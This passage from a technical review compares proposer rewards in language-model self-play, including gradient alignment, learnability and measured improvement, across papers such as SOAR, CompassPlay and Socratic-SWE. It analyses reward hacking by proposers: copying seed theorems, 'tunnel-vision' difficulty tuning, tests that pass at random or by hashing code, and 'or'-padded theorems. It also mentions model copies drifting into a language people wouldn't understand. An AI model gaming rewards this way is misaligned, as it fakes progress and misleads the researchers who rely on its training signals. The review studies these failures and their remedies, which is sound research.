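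The main results are each run's scores averaged over the last quarter of training. The two versions that trained the proposer had three runs each, and the version that trained only the solver had one.

| Training | Three coding tests (%) | Five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward, 1 − *p* | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

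Alignment beat the difficulty reward on all eight tests. The coding gain of 1.5 points looks reliable, because the runs varied little. The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is larger but less certain, because scores differed a lot between the three aligned runs. Its standard error is about 1.8 points if all the runs are treated as independent. In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than leaving the proposer untrained, which fits the small effect Zhao and colleagues found for it.

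The more reliable gain came in coding, which is odd because the target problems were mathematical. The two subjects may share a lot of reasoning, or the reward may be higher for clear, conventional questions, which would help with almost anything. A run with an irrelevant target, such as poetry, would separate these explanations, but *CompassPlay* doesn't include one.

Computing the gradients made each step about 37 per cent slower, so the improvement is smaller when both rewards get the same GPU time. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward scored higher in both subjects. After 69, alignment was ahead by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The full aligned runs used 95 GPU-hours and the difficulty runs 71, and *CompassPlay* doesn't show what the difficulty reward would have achieved with another 24. Alignment still used far less compute than rewarding measured improvement, as SOAR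 does. A single run of the paper's own version of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and scored much lower.

Another pair of runs compared the cosine with the dot product, using gradients estimated from attempts. The dot product led in mathematics until about step 160 and then fell behind. Over the last quarter of the runs, the cosine was ahead by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics. This would be consistent with the proposer gradually learning to inflate its gradients, but each method was run only once, and chance could explain a difference of this size in mathematics.

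### Copying when the proposer sees the target

*CompassPlay* also tried the idea on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean theorems, without outside proofs as a target. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, called the seed, and writes a related one. The solver's own proof of the seed supplies the target gradient, and up to four accepted proofs of the new theorem supply the question's gradient.

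The easiest way to match the seed's gradient is to copy the seed. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems were near-copies. At round 39, 77.5 per cent were identical to the seed except for names and spacing, compared with 0.3 per cent under the difficulty reward.

The remedy is to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that the new theorem and the seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share eight of their ten distinct tokens, the reward falls to a fifth of the cosine, and an exact copy gets no reward. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent of eligible theorems from round 60 to round 150.

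With the corrected reward, the model solved 2,031 of the target theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The corrected reward passed 2,010 after 93 rounds, which saved 40 per cent of the GPU-hours. Progress had slowed by then, so a lead of 21 theorems amounts to many rounds. Each method had a single run.

Removing parts of the reward gives some evidence that alignment itself helped. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the combined reward was 13.6 theorems ahead of the difficulty reward. Alignment without the novelty factor was 3.1 ahead, despite the copying, and novelty without alignment was 7.9 behind. These margins are small, and each reward was tested in only one run.

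The choice of target is also doubtful here. The solver has already proved the seed, so a matching gradient mainly strengthens a proof it can already write. This helps with the unproved theorems only if they need similar steps.

### Socratic-SWE: bugs that teach common repairs

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient direction for software repair, where a question is a bug planted in a real repository. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, both plants and fixes the bugs. Before planting a bug, it reads a "skill", a note about patterns in the solver's earlier successes and failures. A larger model writes these notes from records of past attempts.

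Each bug has to pass four checks: the files must be well formed, the task must refer to code that exists, the tests must run reliably, and at least one repair must work. A bug that fails any of them gets no reward. For one that passes, the reward is the cosine between its gradient and a target gradient from 100 trusted repair tasks. These tasks come from the BeyondSWE collection and cover several programming languages. The solver doesn't train on them.

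Unlike CompassPlay, Socratic-SWE estimates both gradients from scored attempts. Once per round of 12,000 new tasks, the solver tries each of the 100 target tasks eight times. For the planted bugs, the system reuses attempts already made for the fourth check. Together, the gradient calculations take 1.3 of the 15 hours in a round. This share is small mainly because running the solver in real repositories is so slow.

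Estimates from so few attempts are noisy. To measure the noise, Xiao and colleagues computed the target gradient twice from separate sets of attempts and correlated the results.

| Target tasks | Correlation between two estimates | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 49.2 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 50.4 |
| 200 | 0.74 | 50.6 |

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, each estimate should correlate with the noise-free gradient at about the square root of the figure in the table, which is 0.78 for 100 tasks. That is enough to give a rough direction. But the correlation accounts only for the noise from repeated attempts, not for whether these 100 tasks represent the repairs that matter.

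The direction of the target gradient also changes as the solver learns. Keeping the first target gradient for all three rounds lowered the final score by 1.4 points, while recomputing it three times as often raised the score by only 0.2 points.

After three rounds, Socratic-SWE raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6 to 50.4 per cent. The best of five other self-play methods, which also plants bugs and tests the repairs, reached 47.0. An adapted Absolute Zero reached 44.4, and an adapted R-Zero fell to 41.8, probably because voting works poorly for software patches. Socratic-SWE also scored highest on three other benchmarks, including one of general terminal work.

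This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the other methods lack the skill notes. Removing the notes lowered Socratic-SWE's score by 4.2 points, more than any change to the reward did. A cleaner test replaced only the proposer's reward.

| Proposer's reward | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty, 1 − *p* | 47.4 |
| Even odds, as in R-Zero | 48.2 |
| Bell-shaped curve, highest at *p* = ½ | 48.8 |
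| Gradient alignment by dot product | 49.4 |
| Gradient alignment by cosine | 50.4 |
| Cosine multiplied by a bell-shaped curve | 50.6 |

The rewards rank in the order that the argument for direction predicts. But the cosine leads the best difficulty-based reward by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, and each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. Xiao and colleagues report no repeated runs. CompassPlay has a similar result with a different model and kind of task, and together the two experiments make a real but modest advantage more likely than either does alone.

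Xiao and colleagues argue that adding difficulty brings only a tiny gain because the cosine already accounts for it. They say trivial and impossible tasks produce gradients near zero and so get low scores. But a small gradient doesn't imply a low score, because the cosine divides by the gradient's size and can still be 1. When every attempt earns the same reward, the gradient is exactly zero and the cosine is undefined, so the score depends on what value the code assigns in that case. Noise is a better explanation. A gradient from one lucky success in eight attempts contains a lot of random error, which pulls the cosine towards zero.

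The bell-shaped reward often favoured bugs in obscure parts of libraries, which the solver sometimes fixed by luck. The gradient reward favoured more common mistakes, such as a loop that runs one time too many or arguments in the wrong order. Those mistakes were frequent in the target tasks, so the reward was working as intended.

### The target is outside information

A reward for gradient size needs only the solver and the question, but a reward for direction also needs a target that someone has to choose. The direction rewards described here are therefore not purely intrinsic, although they are still proxies. CompassPlay's coding version uses 32 problems with solutions, and Socratic-SWE uses 100 tasks with tests. Even CompassPlay's Lean version, which uses no outside proofs, starts from a collection of theorems that people selected.

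The 100 target tasks influence every bug the proposer learns to write, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that their system needs no existing repair tasks for training is true only of the solver. They acknowledge that the method may work less well if the target tasks don't resemble the work the solver will eventually do.

The target also complicates the comparison with difficulty rewards, which don't use these problems. Some of the advantage may come from the extra information rather than from a better use of the solver's gradients. A useful baseline would be to train the solver directly on the target problems as well as on its own questions, but neither paper reports this. If that worked equally well, there would be little reason to compute gradients for every question, though 32 problems are probably too few for the solver to train on for long.

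### Rewarding answers for small gradients

In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward small gradients, which seems to contradict the case for rewarding large ones. Their method, VIGOR, uses existing questions rather than a proposer. It samples eight answers to each question and gives the highest reward to the answer with the smallest gradient.

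The gradient comes from the loss on the sampled answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the solver gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The size of the gradient with respect to an answer's own score inside the model is 1 minus the answer's probability, so it is 0.1 for the likely answer and 0.9 for the unlikely one. A small gradient is therefore a sign that the solver is already confident in the answer, as is agreement between answers.

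That signal tracked correctness. Early in training Qwen2.5-3B-Base on MATH, 70.5 per cent of the answers with the smallest gradients were right, compared with 52.7 per cent of those with the largest. Ten steps later the gap had narrowed, with 72.3 and 63.4 per cent right.

VIGOR corrects for length because the gradients of individual tokens partly cancel when the loss averages over a long answer. Answers of about 250 tokens had gradients of about 180, while answers four times as long had gradients of about 90. Multiplying by the square root of the length makes the two nearly equal. Without this correction, the smaller model learned to write longer and longer answers, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, fell to almost zero. VIGOR then ranks the eight answers and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1, so that a few extreme gradients can't dominate.

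VIGOR raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average on three mathematics tests from 42.6 to 69.8 per cent. Training on true answers raised it to 67.1, and the self-certainty reward to 66.5. Adding VIGOR's ranking step to self-certainty brought that score to 68.0, so part of VIGOR's lead came from the ranking. When Wen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems, VIGOR scored lower on code tests than self-certainty did, at 23.6 per cent against 25.4. The main run for the larger model lasted only 66 steps. Accuracy held up in a run of 198 steps, but majority voting has also looked stable for that long before collapsing.

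VIGOR can use the opposite sign because it compares answers to the same question, where a small gradient suggests that an answer is probably right. When the gradient is small for a whole question, the solver seems to have little left to learn from it. A proposer rewarded for small gradients would therefore do best by writing questions that the solver already answers with confidence, such as trivial ones.

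## Measured improvement: the case against proxy rewards

A proposer can raise any of these proxies without making the solver better, so Sundaram and colleagues argue for rewarding improvement itself. Their system, SOAR, rewards the proposer only when training on its questions raises the solver's accuracy on real problems. It therefore needs no special rule against degenerate questions, since the proposer gets no reward for them unless training on them helps.

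Graves and colleagues had already used measured progress as a reward in 2017, and *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) trained a teacher to pick sub-tasks for another learner, with that learner's relative improvement as the reward. Those teachers chose among existing tasks, whereas SOAR's proposer has to write new ones.

### Problems the solver always fails

Sundaram and colleagues tested SOAR where ordinary training had stalled. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct attempt every problem in three collections of competition mathematics 128 times and kept only those it failed every time. That left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP, and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each group for training and half for testing. They took the MATH problems from the official test set because the model scored 60 per cent on the official training problems and only 37 per cent on the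 test problems. This gap suggests that it had already seen some of the training problems.

Problems this hard give the solver almost nothing to learn from. But a model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write exercises on the chain rule, and practising them might help it solve the difficult problem. SOAR tests whether a proposer can learn to write such stepping stones.

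### How SOAR scores a set of questions

The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model. The proposer receives a list of topics, such as algebra and geometry, and must write an original problem that takes at least two or three steps, along with its answer. Its prompt contains no example problems because the proposer often copied them in early trials. The system only discards outputs in the wrong format, and no program checks whether the question makes sense or the answer is right.

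Each step then runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 questions with answers.
2. The system draws 64 of the hard training problems at random. The proposer never sees them.
3. For each set, four copies of the solver train separately for ten updates, using eight questions per update.
4. Each copy answers the 64 hard problems once. Its gain is its accuracy minus the solver's accuracy before training, and the set's reward is the average gain of its four copies.
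5. The proposer's parameters move towards the sets that did better than the others, and the solver returns to its earlier state.

Suppose the four sets raise the number of hard problems solved by 0, 1, 1 and 3. The update compares each set with the average of the other three, so the last set is ahead by 2.33 problems and the first is behind by 1.67. Subtracting the solver's earlier accuracy lowers all four rewards equally, so it doesn't affect this update, but it matters for deciding when the solver has improved enough to keep the change.

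SOAR makes that decision by averaging the rewards of the last three steps. If the average exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra problem in 64, a trained copy becomes the new solver. SOAR picks the best set and promotes the copy with the median gain, so that one lucky training run doesn't decide the outcome. From then on, the proposer has to improve a better solver. In one HARP run, the rewards rose from step 18 to step 27, fell after the promotion, and rose again until a second promotion around step 86.

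SOAR's *selected questions* are the questions in the sets that led to promotions, and a run produces between 128 and 256 of these questions. In one run, they shifted from word problems about gardens and bags of coloured items to short algebra and calculus equations.

### What the selected questions added

To test the selected questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh solver on them and on the hard training problems, then measured *pass@k* on the hard test problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, averaged over the problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then for that problem

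pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, its pass@32 on that problem is 28 per cent. The chance that 128 attempts all fail is also 28 per cent, which explains how the untrained model can solve some problems that it had always failed before.

The table gives pass@32 in per cent. For OlympiadBench, the two SOAR figures come from proposers rewarded on MATH and on HARP, in that order.

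| What the solver trained on | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's selected questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6, 12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 new questions from SOAR's proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0, 11.1 |
| Hard problems and 128 questions from a learnability-trained proposer | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
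| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 chosen MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

The selected questions added 9.3 points on MATH and, before rounding, 4.2 on HARP. On MATH, the solver got about 68 of the 360 test problems right at least once in 32 attempts, instead of about 35. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, or from about two problems to six. The gains are large relative to direct training, but the solver still fails most of these problems.

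Direct training with four times as many attempts per problem added only 2.8 points, and its results varied a lot between runs. The model also didn't need to be good at solving hard problems to write useful questions. Sundaram and colleagues found that SOAR's trained proposer did no better than the original model on the hard MATH test problems.

On MATH, a random sample of 128 real MATH problems helped more than the selected questions did, and needed no search. On HARP, the selected questions did about as well as the 128 MATH problems and better than 128 ordinary HARP problems, which reached 8.7 per cent. Someone with a supply of easier problems should probably use them. SOAR would be most valuable in a subject that, unlike mathematics, has hard problems but few easier ones.

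### A proposer rewarded for learnability

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with a learnability reward. The solver attempted each question 32 times, and the reward followed Absolute Zero's formula, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. There was no verifier, so an attempt succeeded if it matched the proposer's own answer. On their project page, they describe this reward as favouring questions the solver gets right about half the time, but with 32 attempts the average reward is highest at a solve rate of about 11 per cent.

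The proposers trained with the learnability reward gave worse and less predictable results. Some wrote very useful questions, but solvers trained on questions from one of the three made little or no progress on any of the collections. Solvers improved at similar rates regardless of which SOAR proposer wrote their questions.

The learnability-trained proposers also wrote a much narrower range of questions. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct questions a set contains. A language model turns each question into a vector, and a program records how similar each pair of vectors is. The score is

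V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of questions. A set of 128 copies of one question scores 1, a set split evenly between copies of two unrelated questions scores 2, and 128 completely unrelated questions score 128.

Sundaram and colleagues also had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check the questions and their answers.

| Source of questions | Vendi score | Well posed (%) | Fully correct answer (%) | Arithmetic error (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
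|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.91 | 53.6 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 42.4 |
| Learnability-trained proposer | 10.82 | 63.5 | 55.5 | 5.7 | 33.6 |
| SOAR's trained proposer | 31.99 (MATH), 34.66 (HARP) | 70.0 | 36.5 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| SOAR's selected questions | 28.33 | 64.6 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 31.3 |

The original preprint gives the Vendi score of the selected questions as 31.75 in its text but 28.33 in its table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, since both values are far above 10.82. In the abstract of their version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Sundaram and colleagues still claim that SOAR avoids diversity collapse, but they give no figure.

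### How fair the comparison was

The selected questions had an advantage because SOAR kept only sets that had already led to a promotion. In a better comparison, which uses 128 new questions from each trained proposer, SOAR leads by 5.0 points on MATH and 1.6 on HARP. Each lead is a little under two standard errors if every solver's training run is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because several solvers trained on the same proposer's questions.

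The number of proposers is also small. One of the three learnability-trained proposers failed, and none of the eight SOAR proposers did. If one of the 11 was going to fail regardless of its reward, there was a 27 per cent chance that it would be one of the three trained on learnability. The failure on all three collections counts as one failure, because the same proposer supplied the questions each time.

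SOAR's reward also used information that the learnability reward lacked, namely 359 hard MATH problems or 714 hard HARP problems, with their answers. The experiment therefore varied both whether the reward measured improvement and whether it used the target problems. The OlympiadBench results help to separate these effects, because neither reward used problems from that collection. The SOAR proposers rewarded on MATH did no better there than the learnability-trained ones, at 9.0 against 9.1 per cent, though those rewarded on HARP reached 11.1. A fairer comparison would use a proxy that also draws on target problems, such as CompassPlay's gradient alignment, which estimates a question's training value with far less computation.

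The learnability-trained proposers also lacked R-Zero's penalty for near-copies and Absolute Zero's prompts with earlier questions to avoid. To match SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues gave every question the average reward of its set of 64, although a solve rate can score each question separately. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for SOAR, then used the same ones for the learnability reward. In describing the learnability runs, they mention sampling answers from the solver but not training it. If the solver stayed fixed, a kind of question that earned a high reward would never have become too easy, so the proposer could have kept writing it.

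SOAR's proposer may have stayed more diverse partly because its reward changed it less. The reward is noisy, and 64 questions share it, so it probably changes the proposer slowly. A proposer that had barely changed would keep the original model's variety whatever its reward. SOAR's proposer did change somewhat, since its share of ambiguous questions fell from 42.4 to 21.3 per cent. The learnability reward rose smoothly during training while diversity fell. Comparing the two kinds of proposer at equal distances from the original model would show whether rewarding measured improvement preserves diversity or just changes the proposer less.

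Some of SOAR's gain comes without training the proposer. On MATH, questions from the untrained proposer also helped more than direct training did, and in the best runs they helped about as much as SOAR's questions. Training the proposer mostly made good results more reliable. Absolute Zero also got most of its gain without training the proposer.

These experiments support the claim in the ICML abstract that rewards for measured improvement outperform "intrinsic learnability rewards". The original abstract made the broader claim that they outperform "intrinsic reward schemes", but Sundaram and colleagues didn't test a proposer rewarded by majority vote, preference scores or gradients. All the published figures come from one model with 3 billion parameters. In the talk slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram reports the same trends in new results with 8-billion-parameter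 models but gives no numbers.

### Why wrong answers did so little harm

SOAR's selected questions helped more than those from the learnability-trained proposers, although far fewer of them had correct answers. One selected question asks for x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and is paired with the answer 3, even though the equation has two unknowns. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a solver stuck on hard problems.

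A simpler explanation is that many of the wrong answers had no effect. If the supplied answer is wrong, the solver will rarely give it, so all the attempts are marked wrong and the group produces little or no gradient. A set of 128 questions would still contain about 42 with correct answers, and those could account for most of the improvement.

Some groups still provide a training signal, because the solver's reward in SOAR has four levels. A correct final answer gets 120 points. A wrong answer in the required format gets 20 if the expected answer appears somewhere in the response and 10 if it doesn't. Anything else gets 0. So even a question with a wrong answer can teach the solver to format its answers properly. But direct training on the hard problems uses the same points, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain why SOAR does better.

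Training new solvers after removing or correcting the questions with wrong answers would show whether those questions contributed anything. Sundaram and colleagues don't report such a test. Their comparison with the learnability-trained proposers can't answer this, because those proposers' questions were more often correct but also much less varied.

The two rewards probably explain the difference in correctness. A proposer trained on learnability earns nothing for a question unless at least one of the solver's 32 attempts matches the proposer's answer. This is a rough check on the answer, and the share of questions with arithmetic errors fell from 23.7 to 5.7 per cent. SOAR has no such check on individual questions, and the share rose to 29.0 per cent.

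### What it costs to measure improvement

A SOAR run used 32 high-end graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours. This is about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours in total, or 6 to 15 for each selected question. Training one new solver to test the questions took about 96 GPU-hours, so the search used 16 to 20 times as much GPU time as an ordinary training run.

This weakens the comparison with extra direct training. Sundaram and colleagues point out that four times the sampling did not reproduce SOAR's gains, but that still took much less compute than SOAR. More direct training might not have helped anyway, since scores from training on the hard problems alone fell late in long runs. A stronger test would use as much compute as SOAR on other simple methods, such as having the untrained proposer write thousands of questions and keeping those the solver sometimes gets right.

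Measured improvement can also give unstable results, despite the compute it requires. In one variation, the proposer wrote the question first and the answer in a second turn, while the reward stayed the same. No run promoted an improved solver more than once, and the trained proposers' questions led to a pass@32 of 8.0 to 11.4 per cent on MATH, compared with 19.1 per cent for the standard version. Removing promotion altogether also made the proposer's questions less useful.

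### Whether the proposer could overfit to the reward problems

Measured improvement still depends on the problems and the solver used to measure it. In 200 steps, SOAR tests solvers on each hard MATH training problem about 36 times, so the proposer could learn to write questions that raise accuracy on those problems and little else.

Overfitting to the individual training problems can't explain most of the gain. The proposer never sees those problems, so it can't copy them, and the reported gains come from separate test problems. The selected questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which wasn't used in the reward.

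Overfitting to the solver is harder to rule out. Sundaram and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter model to filter the problems, reward the proposer and test the questions, so the questions may correct weaknesses that other models don't have. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutoring models by rewarding a simulated student's learning gains, raises a similar concern about training with one frozen student. SOAR's solver changes with each promotion, but this happens only a few times in a run, and the solver always descends from the same model. Training a different model on the selected questions would be a simple test.

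In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the way improvement was measured determined whether the reward favoured teaching students or just telling them the answer. SOAR's proposer can't give away answers to problems it never sees, but its reward depends only on the solver's final answers. Questions that taught the solver to guess more plausible numbers could therefore raise the reward without improving the solver's reasoning. Guessing is especially effective under pass@32, which requires only one correct answer in 32 attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, random guessing passes 81 per cent of the time. Checking the solver's reasoning on the newly solved problems would show how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

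## Whether questions of the right difficulty are useful questions

A learnability reward takes far less compute than measuring improvement because it relies on the assumption that practising on a question will help if the solver gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Defenders of these rewards reason that whatever the solver can learn next must lie between the questions it always gets right and those it always gets wrong. Critics accept this but object that many useless questions also lie in between, and that these may be easier for a proposer trained on the solve rate to write.

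### How a proposer can fix the solve rate

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, set out the critics' argument in detail, although their own system uses a learnability reward. In that system, one model with 32 billion parameters plants bugs in real software repositories and also repairs them. As proposer, it damages the code, then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it sees what the proposer removed from the tests and has to make the original tests pass again. If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

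r = −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks

r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

With α at 0.8, the value Wei and colleagues use, the reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts, 0.1 for one it fixes four times, and −0.575 for one it fixes seven times. For bugs that pass the checks, this reward equals Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8. Both rewards therefore rank those bugs in the same order, and with eight attempts both are highest, on average, at a true solve rate of about a quarter. The choice of α only affects how a valid bug compares with an invalid one.

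A proposer can earn that maximum without teaching the solver anything useful, by holding the solve rate at a quarter whatever the solver does. The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random one time in four. If the rules require a test to give the same result every time, the test can compute a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only for a quarter of the possible numbers. Each repair then gets a consistent result, but that result doesn't depend on whether the repair is correct. If the rules also protect the tests, the proposer can add a function that fails at random and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find it.

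Wei and colleagues describe a second kind of proposer, a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which needs no control over the tests. It finds one parameter that sets the difficulty, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, and keeps adjusting it as the solver improves. The parameter can also be the number of steps chained together in a question. If the solver gets one kind of step right 70 per cent of the time, a question that needs four such steps has a solve rate of about 24 per cent. When practice raises the solver's accuracy to 90 per cent a step, the proposer can bring the solve rate back to about 25 per cent by using 13 steps, without writing any other kind of question.

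Tunnel vision is probably the greater danger in practice. To use a random test, the proposer has to discover a particular trick, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable proposer may not do so if it is unaware of its own training setup. Tunnel vision can develop gradually, because each extra digit or step earns a little more reward. The resulting questions have some value, at least at first, since a solver that practises long multiplication gets better at it, but the solver practises nothing else.

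Wei and colleagues suggest remedies that amount to optimising the reward less. They recommend basing the tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents, and ending self-play before the proposer moves far from the strategy in its original instructions. Even with this early stop, the proposer can still learn to write valid bugs and judge difficulty roughly. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued human text, since two copies of a model can communicate well in a language that people wouldn't understand.

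### What the reward added in software repair

These arguments are theoretical, but Wei and colleagues' system improved steadily over 150 training steps, gaining 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 repair tasks.

The solve rate seems to have contributed little to the solver's performance. When Wei and colleagues replaced the reward with one based only on whether a bug was valid, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard.

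The instructions to the proposer had a clearer effect. When the proposer was told only to introduce a bug, it made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and the solver learned least from these. The solver learned more from bugs made by removing large pieces of code, and most from a mixture of removals and reversals of past changes to the repository. All three versions used the solve-rate reward, so the reward did not make up for a poor kind of bug. The differences were modest, though, and the comparisons on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about 2 points.

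Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play also did worse than training on new bugs written throughout the run. New bugs therefore helped, but apparently not because the reward tuned their difficulty. If the reward hardly changed the proposer, it could also do little harm, so these runs don't show what happens when a proposer is optimized for difficulty over a long time.

### Longer training with a Guide

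Bailey and colleagues trained their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, for about 200 rounds on their 3,323 Lean theorems, generating over six billion tokens. The solver and the proposer both start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which its developers had already trained to write Lean proofs. A third copy, the Guide, stays frozen and scores relevance and clarity, and the solve-rate reward is multiplied by this score.

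The Guide compares each new theorem with the unsolved target that prompted it. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. Suppose a new theorem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary premises. Its score is 7 out of a possible 8. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, which the system then rescales along with the rest of the batch. An equally relevant theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets nothing, whatever its solve rate.

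Bailey and colleagues developed this rubric by reading the proposer's theorems during a long trial run, and they instructed the Guide to mark down the faults they found. The top complexity ratings describe conclusions that join unrelated claims with "or", a fault that had appeared without the Guide. The rubric targets this fault directly, so the Guide predictably prevented it. A better test of the Guide is whether the solver proved more of the target theorems.

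The ablations changed what the proposer saw and what it was rewarded for.

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Solve-rate reward | Guide | Rank by targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Untrained proposer | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| No targets in the prompt | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

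The best evidence for the critics comes from comparing the two versions that had the solve-rate reward but no Guide, which differed only in whether the proposer's prompt included a target. With a target, practising on the proposer's hard theorems helped the solver prove the targets. Without one, the proposer still wrote plenty of theorems that were hard for the solver, and Lean still checked every proof, but practising on them helped no more with the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Those theorems may have taught the solver something else.

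The second and third rows support the defenders' view. With a target in the prompt, training the proposer on the solve rate alone worked better than not training it, even though its theorems degenerated. A learnability reward at least keeps the proposer supplying theorems that the solver can practise on. The untrained proposer kept writing the same range of theorems, and the solver soon mastered most of them, so it had less and less to practise on.

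### Why theorems filled up with "or"

Without the Guide, the proposer wrote far more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, yet the solver proved fewer targets. The increase came after about 4 million generations, when conclusions made of statements joined with "or" became dominant. Fewer than 10 per cent of the target theorems use "or" in this way. The proposer's conclusions also became, on average, nearly ten times as long as those of the target theorems.

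A likely reason is that "or" gives the proposer fine control over difficulty. "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so the proposer can take a claim that is easy to prove and add irrelevant ones, each of which makes the provable part a little harder to find. This is tunnel vision in Lean, with the proposer adjusting difficulty through the number and length of the claims. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their examples fit it. After 195 rounds, the full system's proposer responded to a target theorem about side lengths with a related theorem that assumed an order for the lengths, as a proof by cases would need to do. Without the Guide, the proposer responded to the same target with a convoluted set of alternatives joined by "or".

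### How much the Guide helped

To estimate where each version would end up with unlimited training, Bailey and colleagues fit a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *C* is the number of generations, R₀ is the share solved at the start, C_mid is the midpoint of the climb, and *B* sets how steep the climb is. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *A* was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, a gap of about 53 theorems.

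That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If the other curve is equally uncertain, the gap is only about one standard deviation of the difference. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6 per cent, about as much as removing the Guide did. These figures don't include variation between training runs.

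The actual counts are somewhat better evidence, because the full system was ahead at every point in training. But the counts are running totals, which never go down, so an early lead tends to last and the hundreds of points on the curve amount to one comparison. The Guide clearly kept the theorems readable and probably helped the solver a little, but showing it targets seems to have mattered more.

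Self-play's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is more secure, and its fitted ceiling is 7 per cent higher. The ordinary method left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million generations, and self-play solved nearly 10 per cent of these in 8 million generations. This slightly overstates self-play's advantage, since a second run of the ordinary method would probably solve some of them too. After 6.3 million generations, the smaller self-play model had also solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves in four attempts at each. By then, it had used roughly 1,900 generations per target, including those on the proposer's theorems.

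Bailey and colleagues also report that the solver trained on more of a target's related theorems as it came closer to solving that target. This could happen because the related theorems helped the solver reach the target, but it would also happen if the solver were improving at that area of mathematics for other reasons, since the target and its related theorems would become provable at about the same time.

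### When the solver stops varying its answers

A solve rate depends on both the question and how much the solver's attempts vary. Imagine two solvers that each attempt a set of similar theorems, with eight attempts per theorem. One writes almost the same proof every time, so it proves half of the theorems on all eight attempts and the rest on none. The other varies its approach and proves each theorem about four times. Their average accuracy is the same, but the proposer gets no reward for any of the theorems with the first solver.

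This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver's entropy, or the randomness of its output, fell quickly. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, which left the proposer almost nothing to learn from, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

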